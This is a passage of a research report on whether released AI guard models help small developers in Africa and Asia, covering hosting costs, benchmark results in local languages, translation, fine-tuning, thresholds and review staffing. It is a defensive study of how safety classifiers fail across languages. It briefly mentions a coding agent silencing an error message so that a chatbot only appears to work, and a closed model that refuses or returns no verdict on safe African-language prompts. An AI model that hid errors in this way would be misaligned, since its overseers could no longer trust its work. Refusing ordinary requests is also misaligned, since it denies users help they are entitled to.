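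Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) surveyed research institutions in March and April 2026 for *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* and kept 67 usable responses. The average score for computing readiness was 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPUs were among the weakest areas. Institutions blamed import restrictions, high prices and administrative delays. Many that had the hardware lacked people who could manage groups of GPUs or the software that runs on them.

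The institutions rated themselves, and they heard about the survey through the organisers' mailing lists, professional networks and LinkedIn, so the average may not be typical. They are also research bodies rather than start-ups. Still, the finding about staff is relevant to guard models. Korir and colleagues argue that extra hardware is much less useful without good software and support. A university given a free GPU might take months to get a guard model running on it.

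The newest chips are still difficult to rent locally. Spheron's *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026) reports that in July 2026 none of Amazon, Google or Microsoft let customers rent an H100 or anything newer on demand from an African data centre. Cassava, an African technology company, was running 3,000 of a planned 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, and had committed all of them to large customers. Spheron rents out GPUs elsewhere, so it benefits if local supply looks scarce.

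The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a chip like the H100, but few other guard models do. Shieldstral and the small encoder models run on much less powerful hardware. For most guards, the price of an ordinary machine and its distance from the developer matter more than the lack of H100s in Nairobi. The South African language-technology company Lelapa AI says that African start-ups rent computing from overseas at inflated prices and over slow connections, but gives no figures.

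*Africa's AI Moment*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), describes one alternative, the shared GPU units that UNDP is setting up in Africa for start-ups and universities to train and test models. These would help a team choose a guard model and set its threshold. To guard a live chatbot, the team would also need a guaranteed share of a machine around the clock.

### How much falling prices help

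In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

If guard models followed the general trend, a million checks that cost $13.54 today would cost about $1 in a year. That strongly supports the view that free release will soon be enough, at least in terms of cost per message. A developer who pays a hosted service by the message should benefit directly if the service passes on the savings.

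A developer who rents a machine benefits more slowly. Much of the fall in cost comes from smaller, better models replacing larger ones, and the hourly price of a given machine doesn't fall nearly as fast. If the GPU is already idle for most of the day, making the guard model 13 times as fast doesn't change the $734 bill. The bill drops only when the developer can move to a cheaper machine. Moving from the GPU machine to the CPU machine cuts it to a fifth, but the developer can do that only once.

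Epoch AI's estimate also concerns benchmark scores in general. It doesn't show that the price of catching harmful messages in Hausa has fallen 13-fold, and there may be no guard model that catches them reliably at any price.

### When cost is the barrier

Cost is most likely to stop a small team that has little traffic, can't send its users' messages to an outside company, and needs a guard model too large for a CPU. A clinic that runs a chatbot might be in this position because of privacy rules. It would pay $734 a month for a machine it uses for a few minutes a day. Several such clinics could save most of that by sharing one machine.

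Cost can also be a barrier for a free service that attracts many users. At a million messages a day, a small guard fits on one or two machines, but a reasoning guard that takes three seconds per message would need at least 35 GPUs without batching, which would cost about $25,000 a month. A nonprofit with no income from its users would have to use a smaller guard, check only a sample of messages, or run the reasoning guard only on messages that a cheaper guard had flagged.

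Hardware is probably not the main obstacle for most other developers. A team that hosts its own chatbot can usually fit a small guard on the same GPU. A team that rents its chatbot over the internet can use a hosted guard or pay about $147 a month for a CPU machine to run one. That is a significant expense for a student group in Dakar, but probably less than the wages of anyone who reviews the messages the guard flags.

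Researchers could settle much of this by running the same five or six guard models on the cheapest machines that developers in Nairobi and Dhaka can rent, using messages in local languages. For each model, they could report the monthly bill, the delay at the busiest hour and the share of harmful messages it missed. For the speed tests, they could use the method in Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI inference on CPUs* (2026), which measures a machine's basic capacity, then its performance under realistically uneven traffic, and finally the gains from tuning the software.

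A funder could test whether small developers would use a guard if it were free to run, which speed tests can't show. It could offer a year of free hosting to a randomly chosen half of a group of these developers, then compare how many in each half have a working guard at the end. If the numbers are about the same, the money would do more good elsewhere.

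## How well released guard models work in local languages

A guard model that runs on a cheap machine still has to work in the language of the messages it checks. Makers publish accuracy scores mostly for English and a few other big languages. Researchers have since tested released guard models in African and Asian languages. Most did worse in those languages, and some missed almost everything they should have flagged.

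Chatbots also produce more harmful output in many of the languages where guard models work worst, so the guards have more to catch there. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages like Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

### Why accuracy drops

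A language model learns languages from huge amounts of web text. It later learns to tell safe from unsafe text using a much smaller set of labelled examples, most of them in English. To flag a threat in Hausa, it has to connect the Hausa words to what it learned from English threats, and it does this badly if the web text included little Hausa.

The amount of text available varies widely by language. Azime and colleagues, who built AfriGuard, list about 2,400 MB of Swahili, 630 MB of Hausa and 5 MB of Wolof in one large web collection. A language with more speakers can have less text. Oromo has about 37 million speakers and 88 MB of text, while Zulu has 27 million speakers and 257 MB.

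A language's script can also matter. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in seven African languages and found that they misunderstood Amharic prompts much more often than Hausa ones, although the two languages have similar resources. This is probably because the software that splits text into tokens handles Amharic's Ge'ez script inefficiently.

Guard-model makers often use machine translation to fill gaps in local-language data. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 test sets and the tools published with them. They found that 77% of the 1.91 million training examples for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, were machine-translated. Such translations can be poor. In the LinguaSafe project, the error rate for Bengali was 71% before a language model and human editors reworked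 the translations, and 12% afterwards.

Translated text also tends to be more formal than what people type. In an Indonesian study covered by the same review, models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers far more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese.

Mixed languages also cause safety tools to block harmless text. Some developers use a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model scores as improbable, because attacks often contain unusual text. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries.

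Finally, a guard model with a fixed list of harms may have no category for a local one. The Indonesian researchers listed seven kinds of harm specific to their country, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. The standard lists behind models such as Llama Guard contain neither. Adding such categories isn't always an improvement, since a filter for separatism could also block peaceful political speech.

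### UbuntuGuard's three test conditions

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models can apply a written policy to conversations in African languages. It started from questions that 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, bankers, lawyers and religious leaders, had designed to draw out bad answers. Google had collected the questions in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda.

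For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and the subject. One Nigerian question is about becoming a pastor, because some young people believe that pastors are rich. Its policy forbids the chatbot from presenting the ministry as a way to get rich quickly.

Two other language models then wrote a pair of short conversations for each question, one that follows the policy and one that breaks it. In the policy-breaking conversation about pastors, the chatbot suggests that starting a ministry could be lucrative. A guard model has to detect this violation even though nothing in the conversation is violent, sexual or criminal.

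The team translated the policies and conversations into 11 African languages with Google Translate and scored the translations automatically. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, read 20 examples apiece to help set a minimum score. The team discarded every example whose policy or conversation scored below that minimum. This removed about a third of the examples, including all those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi. The remaining 2,307 are in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

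Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general models under three conditions: policy and conversation both in English, an English policy with a conversation in an African language, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Type | Both in English | Local conversation, English policy | Both local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Static guard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
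| Llama Guard 3 8B | Static guard | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Static guard, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Static guard, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Static guard, multilingual | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Dynamic guard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Dynamic guard | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Dynamic guard | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
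| Qwen 8B | General | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | General | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 32B | General | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | General | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is the best guard model in every column, but its scores still fall a long way. If it missed violations about as often as it raised false alarms, it would miss about 3 violations in 100 at a score of 97.3, 15 at 84.9 and 22 at 78.3.

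Llama Guard 3 does badly even in English, mainly because Meta trained it on a fixed list of harms that doesn't cover violations such as a misleading remark about pastors' incomes. About half the conversations should break their policy, so a guard model that flagged every one would score about 67. Llama Guard scored 37.6 with local text, which implies that it caught only 23% to 30% of violations, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. Nvidia's NeMoGuard caught fewer than 1%.

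The number of languages a guard model supports is a poor guide to how well it works in them. Qwen3Guard is advertised as supporting 119 languages, but it scored 14 points below Llama Guard 3 on African conversations under an English policy. English scores can also mislead. CultureGuard beats DynaGuard in English but loses to it by 8 points when both the policy and the conversations are in local languages. This reversal fits Orembo's argument about imported evidence, and it would change which model a sensible developer picked.

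Larger guard models don't always do better in local languages. On UbuntuGuard, the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the 20B version under all three conditions, and was 26 points behind with local policies, although it did better in OpenAI's own exam test in 14 languages. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training made the larger model too dependent on English patterns. Safety training can explain only part of the drop, because the ordinary gpt-oss 120B also lost about 16 points when the policy changed from English to the local language.

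Results also vary between African languages. With everything local, the models the team examined by language misjudged 24% of cases in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test cases, so any single model's error rate in that language could easily be off by 15 points.

The drop from English reflects both the guard models' weakness in the language and errors introduced by Google Translate. A native speaker might also misjudge some of the clumsier translations. The English conversations were probably too easy, since language models wrote them to be clearly good or bad and every general model scored above 94. Scores in all three columns could be lower on real conversations.

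### When an English policy works better

A developer who serves Hausa speakers can write the safety policy in English or in Hausa. In UbuntuGuard, 11 of the 15 models did better on local-language conversations when the policy was in English. The gain was 6.6 points for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 29.5 points for the 120B version. The exceptions were DynaGuard, Qwen3Guard, Qwen 8B and, by a small margin, PolyGuard. Unlike Qwen 8B, Qwen 32B did better with the English policy, so developers can't assume that the same policy language will work best for every model in a family.

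Part of the advantage may come from bad translation. Before filtering, translation scores averaged 92 for the Igbo conversations but only 43 for the Igbo policies, compared with 97 and 93 for Swahili. The filter removed the worst policies, but the rest may still have been harder to follow than the English originals. The experiment also included no policies that Hausa or Igbo speakers wrote directly in their own language, which might have worked better.

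In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, tested how the language of a policy affects guard models for a different kind of service. It wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask a chatbot, and used each in English and in a checked Farsi translation. Three chatbots answered all 60 questions. Three guard models then judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi.

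When the language of the policy changed, the guard model Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases (43%), although the language should have made no difference. GPT-5-nano, a small general model used as a guard, switched between pass and fail in about 15% of cases. FlowJudge changed its score by two points or more in only three cases, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, so its consistency is weak evidence of reliability.

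The guard models also gave made-up reasons, more often when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that the answer didn't contain. Under a Farsi policy, a guard model treated a user as Syrian although the question didn't state a nationality. This is a serious problem for small developers, who are supposed to find and fix bad rules by reading the stated reasons.

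A single Farsi speaker provided the human scores, and Mozilla.ai ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the swings in Glider's results may be random. The test is still worth copying because its policy covers dangers that general lists omit, such as advising a political refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled.

Given these results, starting with an English policy is reasonable. Testing the local-language version on the same labelled messages takes little extra work, because only the policy text changes.

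### Existing models on AfriGuard

AfriGuard tests whether models can classify a single prompt as safe or unsafe, a simpler task than UbuntuGuard's. Azime and colleagues gave existing models about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, along with the English originals.

The guard models scored lower than the general ones. In the African languages, nearly half of the guard models scored no higher than ShieldGemma 9B, whose weighted F1 of 53.1 was barely better than guessing. ShieldGemma 27B did worse. The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model adapted to African languages, which scored 90.6. Closed models also did well as a group, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English.

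The guard models also failed in different ways. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard, which was trained for English, mostly missed harmful content, while ShieldGemma and the others tended to flag harmless content. A developer who chose Llama Guard for a Hausa chatbot might see few complaints and conclude that it was working, whereas the models that flagged too much would annoy users from the first day.

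Raising a guard model's flagging threshold fixes over-flagging only if harmful messages get higher scores than harmless ones. If the model can't process the language, the two sets of scores overlap, and any threshold high enough to remove the false alarms also lets harmful messages through.

Models did even worse at identifying the kind of harm. With ten categories to choose from, no guard model averaged more than 33 F1 in the African languages, and many averaged below 10. The best general models reached about 55. Hardly any model recognised "ethical and moral risk", the one category that AfriGuard took only from an African source. The guard models had learned other category lists, so mismatched labels explain part of the failure. But an application often needs the category to decide how to respond, for example whether to show a crisis line instead of a refusal.

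AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard scores aren't comparable. UbuntuGuard tests guard models on whole conversations against a specific policy, while AfriGuard tests them on single prompts against a general idea of harm. The two also appear to calculate F1 differently. On a test where half the items are harmful, a guard model that flags everything gets a plain F1 of 67 but a weighted F1 of 33. UbuntuGuard's scores must be plain F1, or something close to it, because NeMoGuard's 1.4 is far below the weighted F1 of a guard model that never flags anything. So ShieldGemma's 53.1 on AfriGuard doesn't show that it is better than Llama Guard 3, which scored 37.6 on UbuntuGuard.

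### Failures that look like refusals

Azime and colleagues also had a language model judge chatbots' answers to AfriGuard prompts. In African languages, many answers to harmful requests were harmless only because they were garbled, off topic or in the wrong language, so counting only harmful answers would make a model that handles these languages poorly look safer. The open-weight gpt-oss 20B, for example, scored 53.7 out of 100 for language quality in English and 6.4 in the African languages.

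Akinode and colleagues found the same pattern in *TukaBench*. When harmful prompts changed from English to African languages, refusals fell from about 78% to 63% on average across 16 chatbots. Harmful answers barely rose, from about 16% to 17%. Answers that missed the point made up most of the difference, rising from 6% to 20%.

Safety that results from a chatbot misunderstanding prompts can disappear when the chatbot improves. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok 4.3 misunderstood far fewer than Grok 3 and gave somewhat more harmful answers. A developer who upgrades the chatbot should therefore test the whole service again, even if the guard model stays the same.

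### Asia and Latin America

The gap extends beyond African languages. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) ran five safety classifiers (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation API and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian) on test sets covering 18 languages. All five detected harm unevenly across languages. The smaller Granite Guardian flagged a question about setting someone on fire when it was asked in English, but labelled it safe in Bengali, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese.

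The Granite models were the best of the five at catching harmful prompts, but they also flagged many harmless ones. The gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was widest in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Vajjala ran compressed versions of every model except OpenAI's service on a laptop. Compression may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the setup is close to what a small developer would use.

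Singapore is a starker example because the same people use several of the tested languages. Mustafa and Wu quote results in which WildGuard scored 78.9 F1 on Singlish, the local mix of English with Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil, but only 2.3 on Tamil, which means it caught roughly 1% of the harmful Tamil text. Amazon's commercial guardrail scored 66.5 on Singlish and 0.06 on Chinese. Chinese has plenty of digital text, so the cause is more likely a lack of support in the product than a lack of data.

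An average score for one language can also hide a dangerous weakness on one type of harm. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), the paper behind the Singapore test, Amazon's guardrail scored 71.2 on hateful Singlish text but 27.2 on text about self-harm, the score a developer of a mental-health chatbot would need.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), from the SEA-Guard team, covers the rest of Southeast Asia with 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers approved by native speakers. Guard models with strong English scores consistently did worse on the region's languages and cultural topics and often let harmful requests and answers through.

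Languages with more digital text don't always get higher scores. In an Indian hate speech detection competition described by Mustafa and Wu, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English, although Bodo had the least text of the four languages. The Bodo examples were easier, and the people labelling them agreed with one another more often. Good labels help raise scores, but the result doesn't show that computers process Bodo better than English.

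Much less evidence exists for Latin America. None of Mustafa and Wu's 27 safety tests was designed for the region, and they say Indigenous languages of the Americas are largely absent from safety testing. LatAm-RT's 284 Spanish prompts are a start, but nobody seems to have measured how often the main guard models miss harm in Quechua, Guaraní or Nahuatl. Guard models probably do better in Spanish and Portuguese, which have far more text, but that is little evidence of how well they handle local slang and no evidence of how well they handle Quechua.

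### Weaknesses in the tests

Some of the errors attributed to guard models come from flawed tests. Vajjala found that MultiJail, a widely used set of prompts labeled harmful in ten languages, includes "Who are the people getting married?" and "What are the duties of a good wife?" When a guard model reasonably labels these prompts safe, the test counts it as a miss.

Only five of Mustafa and Wu's 27 safety tests systematically measure over-flagging or unnecessary refusals. Eighteen don't account for dialects or mixed languages, and only seven focus on low-resource languages. These counts depend on judgment. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the 37 works, the two reviewers' scores matched exactly only 51% of the time but were within a point of each other 92% of the time.

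Good tests are costly to write. A hate speech dataset in 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions to build, and another project paid its translators between $19 and $54 an hour. Many researchers save money by using a language model to judge the answers, but these judges are also less accurate in the languages where other models do poorly. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to label answers as harmful, refused or off-target. GPT-4.1's labels matched the majority's 80% of the time in Swahili, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges averaged about 69%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

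AfriGuard's reviewers agreed with its AI judge far more often, at 87% or higher. But Azime and colleagues asked them whether they accepted the judge's labels, and people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown. The TukaBench speakers labelled the answers independently, so their lower agreement is probably a better guide to how far to trust an AI judge, though the two projects used different judges and labels.

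### Translating messages into English first

A developer can translate each message into English and run an English guard model on the translation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, includes one that compared this method with multilingual classifiers for detecting toxic text. In that study, translating first worked better in most low-resource languages.

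UbuntuGuard gives a rough upper limit on how much translating conversations into English could help, because its English conversations are the originals and contain no translation errors. Compared with using the local-language conversation and an English policy, perfect translation could raise gpt-oss-safeguard 20B's score by at most about 12 points and Qwen3Guard's by 33. PolyGuard's score would fall by 2 points because it did slightly worse in English.

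Translating real messages into English would help less than translating UbuntuGuard's texts. UbuntuGuard's local-language texts came from Google Translate, so they are easier to turn back into English than what people type on their phones. A coded insult may be translated as an innocent word. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research showing that safety systems miss some harms because their meaning changes in translation.

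The translation tool may also cause problems. Mustafa and Wu describe a project in which ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe text and sometimes altered it. An ordinary translation service is usually a better choice, since a language model that softens threats is useless for this purpose. But ordinary services can also fail for particular languages. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yoruba because it doesn't reliably preserve the marks that distinguish words.

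Translation also costs money and takes time. At an assumed price of $20 per million characters, translating 1,000 messages a day, each 200 characters long, would cost about $122 a month, nearly as much as renting the CPU machine to run a small guard model. Chatbot answers are longer and would cost more. Users' messages would also go to another company, and the asylum seekers in Mozilla.ai's test might have good reason to fear that.

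### Using a general model as the guard

Both African studies found that general models can work as guards. In AfriGuard, they scored far higher than the guard models tested, but those didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard. In UbuntuGuard, only Llama 3.3 70B beat the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard on local-language conversations with an English policy, by less than 3 points. When the policy was also in the local language, only DeepSeek, with 671 billion parameters, beat it, by about 2 points. UbuntuGuard concludes that large general models consistently outperform specialised dynamic guards, but its results table doesn't support that for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best guard.

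The most promising general models for a small developer are those adapted to the region. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, for example, could run on one moderately sized graphics card. Its score of 90.6 was measured on AfriGuard's clear-cut prompts, and it would probably do worse on borderline ones.

Closed general models can also fail to return a verdict. When Claude Fable 5 acted as AfriGuard's judge, it blocked or failed to return most judgments on harmful African-language prompts. It also failed on 11% of the safe ones, compared with 3% in English. An application that uses such a model as a guard needs a rule for messages that get no verdict. Allowing them all would let harmful ones through, but blocking them all would block some ordinary users because of the language they write in.

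### Fine-tuning on local examples

Fine-tuning takes the most work, but it can teach a model about harms missing from imported lists. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned the small chatbot Tiny Aya Earth on AfriGuard's prompts and answers, which raised its weighted F1 for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. The same method helped AfriqueQwen3.5 4B mainly in English and made it worse at naming categories, so fine-tuning that works on one model may not work on another.

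SEALGuard, a guard model for Southeast Asia, shows how hard it is to judge such gains. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it improved the rate of blocked attacks by 48% over Llama Guard on a test they describe as a mix of local and translated prompts. But Tasawong and colleagues say the test consists of English prompts run through Google Translate without human checks. If so, the gain shows that SEALGuard is better at handling translated English, but not necessarily messages written by Thai or Vietnamese users.

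A small team may not need a huge dataset. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a reasoning guard model that beat larger classifiers after training on 1,000 examples. In a project on Hindi chatbots, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Lemofouet and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a chatbot on a new language can weaken its safety training even when every example is harmless. A team that adapts both its chatbot and its guard model has to test both again.

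For most small developers, the cheapest route is to test gpt-oss-safeguard 20B or a regional general model with an English policy on a few hundred of their own labelled messages, untranslated. They can then translate the same messages and check whether the model makes fewer errors. Fine-tuning makes sense if both methods keep missing the same kinds of harm, because developers can use those misses to decide which examples to collect.

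### What would settle the dispute

The results so far indicate that free release is not enough, at least for language, because guard models apply a policy noticeably less well in Swahili or Igbo than in English. Release still helps, since a guard model that scores 84.9 on African conversations is much better than none, and small developers can download it for free.

Researchers still disagree about the remedy because no study has compared all the options on natural local text. A decisive test would use real messages from people in places such as Kano, Kisumu, Dhaka and Cusco, collected with their permission and including slang, mixed languages and borderline questions. At least three native speakers would label each message without seeing how any model classified it. Each policy would have an English version and a local-language version written by a local expert.

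The researchers would then run each message through four systems: a released guard model given the original message, the same guard model given a translation, a general model, and a guard model fine-tuned on local examples. For each language, they would report how often each system missed harmful messages and how often it flagged harmless ones, and they would repeat the runs to measure random variation. They would need roughly 700 harmful messages per language to distinguish a guard model that misses 10% of them from one that misses 15%, or somewhat fewer if both models judged the same messages. UbuntuGuard's test set has only 435 Swahili cases, and about half of them are harmless.

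If translating first scored within a few points of the fine-tuned guard model, funders would do better to pay for translation and testing than for a new model in every language. If it scored much worse, but only on local harms, developers could use a released guard model for ordinary threats and add a small local classifier for those harms. If every system missed a large share of harm in Quechua or Wolof, those languages would first need more basic text and labelled data. Until then, people would need to check the conversations of any chatbot that serves their speakers.

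## Who sets up, tests and supervises the tools

A developer that uses a guard model still needs people to read conversations, connect the model to the chatbot, write the safety policy, choose a threshold and test the result. A five-person start-up rarely has anyone who has done all of this before. AI coding agents, which write and run software from instructions in ordinary language, now do much of the engineering, but they help less with the jobs that depend on knowing the users.

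### Integration

Connecting a guard model to a chatbot takes a programmer who can also run a server. The code is short, and a coding agent can write it, set up the server and check the documentation for requirements that are easy to miss, such as the message format that gpt-oss-safeguard needs. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they have probably reduced the work of integration more than that of any other task here.

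How much a team gains from a coding agent depends on who is using it. The quality of AI-assisted coding varies widely between users, according to *Navigating AI-assisted and agentic engineering in critical safety software*, a paper by Bertucio, Elizabeth and colleagues, who help run ROOST's software projects. If an agent silences an error message instead of fixing the error, an experienced programmer will notice, but a beginner may see only that the chatbot works.

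Coop, ROOST's free review console, needs three data stores, according to ROOST's *Deployment*: PostgreSQL for the main records, Redis for queues of waiting work and Scylla for the history of submitted items. ROOST supplies example settings but no single set of instructions for running a live service. The set-up also creates a sample organisation whose user accounts have default passwords, and the developer has to delete these accounts. If the developer forgets, anyone who tries the passwords could see private conversations or images of abuse. An agent can delete the accounts in seconds, but somebody has to check that it did.

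The team then has to configure Coop for its service. ROOST's *User Guide* tells administrators to define the kinds of content and users they have, enter their policies, and list the actions Coop may trigger, such as suspending an account. The developer's own software has to carry out those actions when Coop calls it. An agent can program that connection, but the company has to decide whether to suspend someone after one threat or after three.

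Agents also depend on the instructions they find. The nonprofit ROOST announced in *Coop 1.0* that administrators could now turn on appeals from a settings screen. The deployment guide still lists that switch as changeable only in the database, so an agent that follows the guide may edit the database directly.

Small teams can manage all this. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes how Kyodo, a messaging platform, had Coop running within a few days for $260 a month. In two weeks, Kyodo caught 19 threats to child safety that ROOST believes the platform would otherwise have missed. Kyodo relied on ROOST's community of developers to solve problems. ROOST is promoting its own product, though, and Kyodo, whose users had sent more than 700 million messages in two years, is far busier than most small developers' chatbots. A team that doesn't want to run servers can pay Musubi, a firm listed on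 ROOST's site, for a hosted version of Coop.

Even a perfectly installed guard model can crash at night, so the owner has to decide in advance whether the chatbot will keep answering without it or stop until someone fixes it. A homework chatbot should perhaps keep answering, and one for people in crisis perhaps shouldn't leave them with no reply at all.

### Writing the policy

Writing a policy takes someone who knows the subject, the users and the local law, and who can write rules that are hard to misread. Deciding what the rules should be is harder than drafting them. Language models are good at drafting, and GPT-5 wrote the policies for UbuntuGuard. A developer can also start from one of ROOST's policy packs.

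The farm-advice chatbot's first rule might be, "Flag requests for information that could help someone harm themselves." A question about how much weedkiller is dangerous to swallow may or may not break this rule. A language model can quickly write 20 versions of the question, run them through several guard models and list where their results differ. Someone who has worked at a poison helpline then has to decide which of the 20 should get an answer.

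ROOST and Musubi taught roughly this method in an hour-long online workshop on 27 October 2026. According to ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), participants needed no background in machine learning. They were to bring the rules for one topic and three to five examples, run them through several open models, and look at where the models disagreed with them or with one another. A disagreement often means the rule is ambiguous, which whoever wrote it can fix immediately.

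A handful of examples can show that a rule is bad, but not that it works well. A guard model that is wrong 45% of the time will still get five out of five right about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score on five examples doesn't rule out an error rate that high.

### Thresholds and the review queue

Choosing a threshold takes some statistics, which a coding agent can do. Given a few hundred labelled messages with scores, the agent can work out within minutes how many harmful messages each threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. The developer has to decide which mistakes are worse and how many flagged messages its staff can read.

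Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are harmful. The guard model catches 80% of the harmful messages, which is 40, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,950 harmless ones, which is about 498. Reviewers get about 538 flagged messages, of which only 40 are harmful. Reading them all at a minute each takes about nine hours.

The table adds two other thresholds for the same chatbot. Their error rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

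| Threshold | Harm caught | Harmless messages flagged | Flags a day | Right flags | Harm missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 1,040 | 45 | 5 | 17.3 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 538 | 40 | 10 | 9.0 hours |
| High | 60% | 1% | 130 | 30 | 20 | 2.2 hours |

Nine hours a day is 63 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. A start-up with five people can't spare that, so it will probably raise the threshold and let 10 more harmful messages through each day. Lack of staff can therefore make a guard model less effective even when the software works as promised.

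The application can refuse a request or show a helpline number automatically, without waiting for a reviewer, and staff can read a sample of the flags later. But then about 498 harmless messages a day get the wrong response, and reviewers who read one flag in ten will see only about four of the 40 correct flags.

A second AI model could sort the queue. If it discarded 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct flags, reviewers would have about 136 flags left and need 2.3 hours, but they would miss four harmful messages. This may work well in English, but AI judges in the TukaBench study agreed with native speakers much less often in Igbo and Amharic. In those languages, it would be safer to use the second model only to set the order in which people read the flags.

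Reviewers also need to look for harm that the guard model missed. In the example, about 9,460 messages passed, and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 of these messages at random has about a one-in-ten chance of finding a harmful one. Messages that scored just below the threshold are a better place to look, although a guard model that works poorly in a language may give its worst misses very low scores. Complaints from users also help reviewers find misses.

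The work takes judgment and some training. A reviewer who finds a message from a suicidal user has to know what the company can do, whom to call and how quickly. Coding agents can build the review queue and keep the records, but the company still needs reviewers who speak its users' languages, such as Luo, and are available at night.

### Testing on local messages

Before relying on any of these figures, the developer has to measure the guard model's error rates on its own users' messages. If a test contains n harmful messages and the guard model misses a share p of them, the usual 95% margin of error is:

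margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a tool misses 20% of 200 harmful prompts, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true miss rate is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. With 50 prompts, the margin is 11 points and the range is 9% to 31%. For the chatbot above, that would mean about 4 to 16 missed messages a day. To halve the margin, a developer needs four times as many prompts.

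Results for a single kind of harm are much less certain. If the 200 prompts cover ten harms equally, each harm has 20 prompts, and a 20% miss rate has a margin of error of 17.5 percentage points. For a mental-health chatbot, most of the test prompts should be about self-harm.

The harmless half of the test matters as much as the harmful half, because it determines how many reviewers the team needs. If a guard model wrongly flags 10 out of 200 harmless messages, its over-flagging rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. At 10,000 messages a day, reviewing the flagged messages could take 4 to 14 hours.

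If 0.5% of messages are harmful, staff would have to read about 40,000 to find 200 harmful ones, which takes 111 hours at ten seconds each. Taking them from the review queue is quicker, but the queue contains only messages the guard model flagged, so a test built from it couldn't show what the model missed. A small team will usually need to combine complaints, a random sample of real messages and prompts written by people who know the users.

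An AI model can also write the test prompts, as Grok 3 did for AfriGuard. But the formula gives the right margin of error only if the test prompts resemble a random sample of real ones.

Once the messages exist, three native speakers could each label 400 of them in a combined 20 hours, at one minute per label. A coding agent can then run the test, calculate the margins of error, and repeat both whenever the model or policy changes. Few start-ups still need a statistician for this, but they do need native speakers to label the messages.

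### Finding people who can label

Hiring those speakers can be difficult even when the budget is small. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) held English-language interviews with 22 AI researchers and practitioners who work on language tools or harmful content detection in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua.

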